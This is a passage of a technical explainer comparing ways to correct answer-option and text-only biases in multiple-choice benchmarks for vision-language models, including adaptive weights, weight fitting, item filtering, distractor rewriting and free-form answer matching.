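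The choice of correction strength matters more in image captioning. In *Beyond Logits*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs and measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image. Without correction, the share was 18.5%. VCD reduced it to 16.2% at a strength of 1, the best they found between 0.5 and 1.5, but raised it to 24.3% at 1.5.

A weight of 1.5 converts to 0.6 on Buzzy's scale, well inside the range where Buzzy's average accuracy barely changed. Several features of captioning could explain the difference. The model generates many words in a row, so an early error affects the rest of the caption. The subtraction also penalizes common words such as "the", which are likely with or without a clear image. The researchers sampled each word at random from the corrected probabilities, which makes the conversion to Buzzy's scale inexact because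 it preserves only the ranking of options.

The same settings can also work in one model and fail in a closely related one. Chen and colleagues found that VCD made Qwen3-VL-8B produce malformed text, such as endless loops, in 12.8% of its replies on POPE and 69.2% on MME, another set of yes-or-no questions about images. The rates for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B were zero and 0.1%. Buzzy can't produce malformed text because it only chooses among the listed letters, so its errors from a poor weight are harder to notice.

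## Alternatives to one fixed weight

Instead of applying one correction weight to every dataset, an evaluator can let the weight vary between items, fit it on labelled data, or change the test so that it needs no weight. Most published attempts correct something other than Buzzy's text-only score, so they test these ideas only indirectly.

### Correcting confident answers less

Adaptive Logit Correction (ALC), one of the methods in the Buzzy comparison, makes a smaller correction when the model is confident. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* describes the procedure. ALC estimates a model's letter preference from prompts without meaningful content and from a random 10% of the real items. For each set of prompts, it averages the probability of each letter and subtracts the mean over the letters. The average of the two results is B(i), the bias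 toward letter i. The corrected score is

score(i) = ℓ(i) − w × B(i)

where the weight w depends on the model's confidence:

w = α / (1 + exp(conf − τ))

Here conf is the largest logit minus the average logit, and the defaults are α = 1 and τ = 2. The weight is 0.88 when all the logits are equal, 0.5 when conf is 2, and close to zero when the model is very confident. In the MMSci example about DNA marks, logits of 5.00, 3.90, 1.42 and 1.42 give a conf of 2.07 and a weight of 0.48. If the model had given one caption a probability of 0.97 and split the rest equally among the other three, the weight would have been 0.19.

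This rule is reasonable for letter preferences, which mostly change answers that a model is unsure about. It would be riskier for text preferences because the text can itself make the model confident. Suppose a wrong caption leads each of the other three by 4.6 logits with the figure, and leads the correct one by 12 without it. The flip threshold is 0.38, so a fixed weight of 0.5 would correct the answer. ALC's rule would give a weight of about 0.19, which is too small to correct it.

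ALC's corrections are also small because B contains probabilities, not logits. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so ALC cannot shift the gap between two letters by more than 0.88 logits. If a model's average probabilities were 0.35 for A and 0.16 for D, PriDe would shift the gap by 0.78 logits, but ALC with a weight of 0.5 would shift it by only about 0.10.

That can still be enough for a model with strong letter preferences and many close decisions. On questions about birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food, ALC never lowered LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy in 20 settings and raised it by up to 21.3 points. For the more accurate Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change ranged from −0.7 to +1.8 points.

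In the Buzzy comparison, ALC's average accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary decoding. Roh and colleagues also tried ALC on the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on charts. Average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 66.9%, and accuracy on MAC fell from 80.7% to 75.5%, a loss of 17 correct answers.

These results provide little evidence about whether confidence is a good guide to the weight, because ALC targets the options' letters, not their content. A fairer test would apply ALC's confidence rule to Buzzy's text-only score, but Roh and colleagues didn't try that combination.

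### Fitting several weights

Loginova, Bezrukov and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, corrected answer bias in models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their method, BOLD, removes one part of each item at a time by replacing the video with black frames, the question with an empty string, or the option texts with bare labels. None of these versions contains enough information to answer properly, so an unbiased model should choose each label equally often.

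Weighted_BOLD gives each of the three versions its own weight:

prior(i) = softmax( Σ w_j × P_j(i) )

Here P_j(i) is the probability of label i in version j, and w_j is that version's weight. The method averages this prior over a sample of items, typically half the dataset, and subtracts its logarithm from the logarithm of each option's ordinary probability. For a single item, before the averaging, the correction shifts the comparison between labels i and k by

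Σ w_j × [P_j(i) − P_j(k)]

Suppose a model gives one label 0.6 and another 0.1 in all three versions. With every weight at 1, the shift is 1.5 logits. Weights of 1, 0.4 and 0 reduce it to 0.7.

The version with black frames resembles Buzzy's text-only pass, but it averages over many items, which removes most of the effect of each option's wording. BOLD therefore corrects mainly for labels and positions, as ALC does.

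Loginova and colleagues fitted the weights to make recall as equal as possible across the labels, so that a model would be about as good at finding a correct answer in the first position as in the last. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and leaves out a different part each time. Unlike unweighted BOLD, the weighted version needs an answer key for fitting, because recall depends on which answers are correct.

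Equal recall and high accuracy are different goals, as the results on the benchmark Video-MME show.

| Model | Accuracy, equal weights (%) | Accuracy, fitted weights (%) | Spread of recall, equal weights | Spread of recall, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA | 32.73 | 32.20 | 19.29 | 17.65 |
| Video-LLaVA | 34.70 | 34.63 | 18.19 | 16.36 |
| SeViLA | 40.19 | 40.04 | 4.11 | 3.78 |

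The fitted weights reduced the spread of recall in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. They raised accuracy in seven and lowered it in five, never by much more than half a point. An evaluator who fits a weight must therefore decide what to optimize. The best weight for MMSci likewise depended on whether one measured accuracy or macro-F1.

### Adjusting the weight to the effect of the image

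Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, let the correction depend on how much the image changes the model's prediction. Their method, CICD, runs the model once with the real image and once with a very different one, keeping the text the same. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, between the two sets of probabilities. If log10(D) is −4 or less, CICD makes no correction. Otherwise, it uses the same formula as VCD, with a strength of

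strength = 1 − log10(D), limited to between 1 and 3

Dividing the strength by one plus itself converts it to Buzzy's scale.

| D | log10(D) | Strength before the limit | Strength used | Equivalent weight in Buzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.00005 | −4.3 | – | No correction | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues designed the rule for models that write descriptions. Some words, such as "the", are equally likely whatever the image shows, and a caption needs them to be fluent. The cutoff exempts these words from correction. Above the cutoff, the researchers interpret a small divergence as a sign that the model is relying on habit instead of the image, so they correct more strongly.

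The rule therefore jumps from no correction to the strongest one as D passes 0.0001. On a multiple-choice test, this jump could change the answer only if the options were nearly tied. Otherwise, when the figure barely changes the probabilities, the flip threshold is close to 1, above both 0.5 and 0.75.

With natural logarithms, D can't exceed 0.69, so the equivalent weight stays between 0.54 and 0.75 whenever CICD makes a correction. Apart from near-ties, CICD would give a different answer from a fixed weight of 0.5 only on items with flip thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, this adaptive rule is therefore close to a fixed weight somewhat larger than 0.5.

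CICD worked well on descriptions, lowering LLaVA-1.5's score on one standard measure of hallucination from 54.6 to 43.8 (lower is better). Subtracting the prediction made without any image, which is closest to Buzzy, left the score at 54.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing the image disrupts models trained mostly on images with text. But on a test like SciFIBench, the second image might be a figure that supports one of the distractors. The researchers compared several cutoffs but did not compare their varying strength with a constant one, so the benefit of varying it is unknown.

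### What closeness to the prior means

*Look Clearly Before Answering* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a small difference between two predictions in almost the opposite way. Its method builds a reference prediction that relies more on language, then sums the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. If the sum is below a cutoff, the method adds three times the reference logits to the original ones. Otherwise, it subtracts the reference with a strength of 1. On Buzzy's scale, the weight jumps from −3 to 0.5 at the cutoff.

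The MMSci example shows how much can depend on such a cutoff. The differences between its probabilities with and without the figure add up to about 0.40, the cutoff that Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. The correct caption would lead by 0.46 logits just above the cutoff, but the wrong caption would lead by about 10.5 just below it. Chen and colleagues' reference prediction is not a text-only pass, so their method might not behave this way on the real item, but any rule that switches between adding and subtracting can change its result abruptly at the cutoff.

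Both approaches improved results in their own tests. The rule by Chen and colleagues, used without the rest of their system, raised LLaVA-1.5's total MME score from 1,648 to 1,779. Agreement between the two predictions can evidently be a reason either to trust the prior or to remove it.

Suppose a model prefers option A by two logits both with and without the figure, but the text alone justifies a lead of only 1.2. In one item, the figure also supports A, by one logit, so A should lead by 2.2 and has a 90% chance of being correct. In another item, the figure supports B by three logits, but the model can't read its small labels. B should lead by 1.8, so A has only a 14% chance of being correct. The divergence is zero and the model's confidence is the same in both items, so no rule that uses only the two sets of scores can tell them apart.

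More passes would help a little. An evaluator could enlarge the figure or replace it with one that clearly contradicts A, and see whether the answer changes. This would show whether the model responds to such figures, but not how often its text-only preference is correct, which can only be measured on items with known answers.

Adaptive rules also have fixed constants. ALC has α and τ, CICD has a cutoff and two limits, and Chen and colleagues' method has two strengths and a cutoff, with the cutoff set to 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.4 for the other two models. Zhao and colleagues chose their cutoff from 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 and confirmed it on separate validation images. But the divergence for the next word of a caption has a very different distribution from the divergence for an answer letter, so there is little reason to expect the cutoff to transfer to scientific multiple-choice questions.

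### Tuning the weight for each field

The most direct solution is to choose a weight for each field using labelled items, then measure accuracy on different items. For Buzzy, this takes little extra computation because an evaluator can save the logits from both passes once and try any number of weights on them.

The main drawback is the need for labelled data. The March results for MMSci allow a rough estimate of how much an evaluator would need. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 increased accuracy by 2.4 points, and an estimated 11% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An evaluator would need about 800 labelled items for the expected gain to equal two standard errors. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.7, where the gain was one point, would take about 2,100 items.

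With only 100 labelled items, an evaluator choosing between weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would pick the worse one about one time in four. In MMSci, only the biological and physical sciences have more than 800 items, and some of these must be kept for the final test. Separate weights are therefore realistic for at most those two fields, unless the best weights differ much more between fields than these benchmark results suggest.

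An evaluator could reduce the risk by moving each field's weight only part of the way from 0.5 toward its own estimate, and further in fields with more data. The regression method, which predicts the correct option from the two sets of logits, should also need fewer items than comparing accuracies, because it uses every item, not just those whose answers change. Both approaches are simple but still need testing on scientific figures.

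Using the test items to choose the weight is tempting when data is scarce, but it inflates the scores. Suppose two weights are equally good, and an evaluator uses the default unless the other one scores higher on the test. The expected inflation is roughly

0.4 × √(s / n)

where n is the number of items and s is the share that change between right and wrong. With s at 11%, the reported accuracy rises by about 0.4 points in a field with 1,000 items and by 1.9 points in a field with 50. In small fields, this false gain would be about three times the 0.6 points that separated the default from the best weights in the March results. Trying more weights would make it larger.

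The data used to fit the weights must also be independent of the data being scored. MMSci can have several questions about panels from one figure, so a random split may put closely related items in both sets. Splitting by article would avoid this. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset, but only if the evaluator scores each part with weights fitted on the others. Loginova and colleagues instead averaged the priors from their five folds and applied the result to the whole dataset, so each item influenced its own correction. The effect was probably small because there were only three weights to fit.

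### Removing items

An evaluator can remove the items that a model solves without the evidence, instead of correcting the model's scores. Cao and colleagues do this with their contamination detector and report that current models score significantly lower on the remaining items.

Much of such a drop can come from the selection itself. InternLM-2.5-7B answered 89.2% of HellaSwag items correctly with the question and 74.9% without it. If an evaluator removed every item the model solved without the question, 25.1% of the items would remain. If the model had also solved all the removed items with the question, its correct answers among the remaining items would make up 14.3% of the original set (89.2 − 74.9). Its score would then be 57% (14.3 / 25.1), even though its ability had not changed.

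Removing flagged items also discards good ones. The detector flags about 26% of items even when a model guesses blindly, so removal would discard about a quarter of a sound benchmark. It would also discard items that a model solves by inferring the question and knowing the answer. *BenchMarker* uses a narrower definition of a shortcut to avoid this.

Filtering also changes the mix of fields. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of questions on law and algebra, and a model solves 60% of the law questions and 25% of the algebra questions from the options alone. Removing these questions reduces law's share of the benchmark from 50% to about 35%. Scores before and after filtering then differ partly because the subjects are weighted differently.

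MMStar applies a similar idea to images, keeping only questions that need them. Human review makes this a stronger check than an automatic filter alone, but a correction weight is still needed. If a filter removes every item that a model answers correctly from the text, the model's text-only favourite is wrong on all the remaining items. This makes r negative in the formula for the best weight, so the best weight is higher than before filtering. Subtracting the text-only preference will then look especially effective, because the filter has removed most of the items where subtraction could do harm.

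The effect should be weaker when the filter uses different models from the ones under test. Buzzy's gains fit this, since they were not clearly larger on MMStar than on MMBench. Qwen3.5-9B gained 2.7 points on both, and GLM-4.6V-Flash gained 1.8 points on MMStar and 3.2 on MMBench. Filters also miss patterns they don't test for. For example, a trained options-only classifier did even better on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, than on the original.

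### Rewriting the distractors

Using better distractors could remove the clues without discarding the items. The simplest method is to take wrong options from other questions in the same subject. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, this sharply lowered options-only accuracy. Someone must check that none of the new options is also correct. Borrowed options may also be unrelated to the question, which makes the item too easy when the model can see the question.

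Making distractors more similar to the correct answer avoids that problem but can increase letter bias, because even a mild preference for a letter can decide the answer when a model can't distinguish the options by their content. The ALC benchmarks control difficulty through how similar the distractors' descriptions are to the correct one. On the hardest bird questions without species names, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have.

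*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found that harder options did not reliably stop models from exploiting the answer choices, and sometimes made the problem worse. Adding distractors written by a language model may introduce new clues, as seems to have happened with MMLU-Pro. Rewriting is therefore a good option when specialists can write and check each distractor, but it is expensive, and an evaluator should repeat the options-only test afterwards.

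### Grading free-form answers

Asking a question without answer options prevents the options from biasing the model's answer. Chandak and colleagues propose doing this and using a second language model to judge whether the reply matches the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. The second model only has to recognize whether two answers mean the same thing, without having to solve the problem.

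Grading is much easier with a reference answer. On the hardest level of MATH, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the rule-based check was 0.72 when it graded replies without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Even Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. The researchers also graded 800 replies by hand on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Recent matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

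Evaluating 17 models on these two benchmarks cost no more with answer matching than with multiple choice, even with a large matcher. Models tended to write longer replies when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then reconsidering when their answer wasn't listed.

The larger drawback is reduced coverage, because leaving out questions that depend on their options removes more than half the items, especially outside science and mathematics. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond items, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when they had to answer freely, and the ranking of several models changed. Both formats used the same items, so the change in subject mix can't explain these differences, but it does limit conclusions about fields such as law and history.

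A vague reply or a list of several answers might also fool the matcher. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside answer-matching results until matchers prove harder to fool.

Free-form grading is a poor fit for caption matching. Many captions could correctly describe the MMSci figure about DNA marks, and a matcher with one reference caption might reject a good description of another feature. A specialist could write a narrower question, such as which parental genome gains 5hmC when PGC7 is missing. The answer, "maternal", is easy to grade, but the item would no longer test whether a model can summarize a whole figure. The model could still give the wrong answer, "paternal", from general knowledge without examining the figure. Free-form grading removes the preferences that the options create, but not those that come from the question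 or from training.

### Models that reason before answering

Buzzy's correction is hard to apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the logits for the final letter mostly reflect that sentence. If the text-only pass includes the same reasoning, B would have nearly the same large lead in both passes. The flip threshold would then be close to 1, and a weight of 0.5 would not change the answer. The model could instead write new reasoning without the figure, but the text-only score would then depend on what it happened to write.

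Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 text benchmarks. In one version, models reasoned about the question first and saw the options only when choosing an answer. In another, they saw the options from the start. Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. But large models that could reason about the options scored significantly higher than they did on free-form questions.

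To measure this advantage, the researchers define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is multiple-choice accuracy, A_FT is free-form accuracy, and k is the number of options. The formula compares a model with one that knows the answer to a share A_FT of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Such a model would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k on the multiple-choice version. With four options and a free-form accuracy of 60%, the expected score is 70%. A model that scores 80% therefore has an E of 0.10, or ten extra correct answers per 100 questions.

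"Exploitation" is a rather harsh name for some of what E measures. A student who can't calculate an answer but knows that three of the four options are impossible has some relevant knowledge, yet E counts this the same as picking the option that looks different. E also counts cases where a model makes a small arithmetic error and chooses the nearest number. The measure works best for questions with short answers that a program can check, which leaves out most questions about scientific figures.

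The researchers also tried adding "none of the above" as an option. In questions with k options, it replaced the correct answer in one of every k questions and a wrong answer in the rest, so choosing it every time would score no better than chance. This reduced the advantage from seeing the options and narrowed the gap between reasoning and other models. The change is easy to make, but it alters the task, because a model must sometimes reject every specific answer. It would also combine badly with Buzzy if the model preferred "none of the above" whenever the figure was missing.

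Delaying the options is harder with reasoning models because many of them start reasoning again when they see the options, while ordinary models can reason first and then reply with a single letter. Raman and colleagues therefore regard the two-stage test mainly as a measure for models that don't always reason.

### Models that hide their scores

If a provider hides the logits, an evaluator can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times, with and without the figure, and counting how often the model picks each letter. This also works for reasoning models, because each reply can include its own reasoning. In the MMSci example, the model would pick C in about 91 of 100 text-only replies and B in about four. The number of Bs would usually vary by chance between two and six, so C's estimated lead over B would fall between 2.7 and 3.8 logits, compared with the true 3.12. If the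 counts with the figure were accurate, the corrected answer would still be B at a weight of 0.5.

The method fails for options that the model almost never chooses. If no text-only reply chose an option, its estimated logit would be minus infinity, so the subtraction would always select it. The evaluator has to assign such options a small probability, and the value used can decide the answer. The method would also need 742,200 requests to collect 100 replies with the figure and 100 without it for every MMSci item.

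Asking the question with the options in several orders and taking a majority vote needs far fewer requests and no correction weight. It can cancel a preference for letters, but not a preference for a caption's wording. Like the reversal product, it may also make a model choose the same wrong option more consistently.
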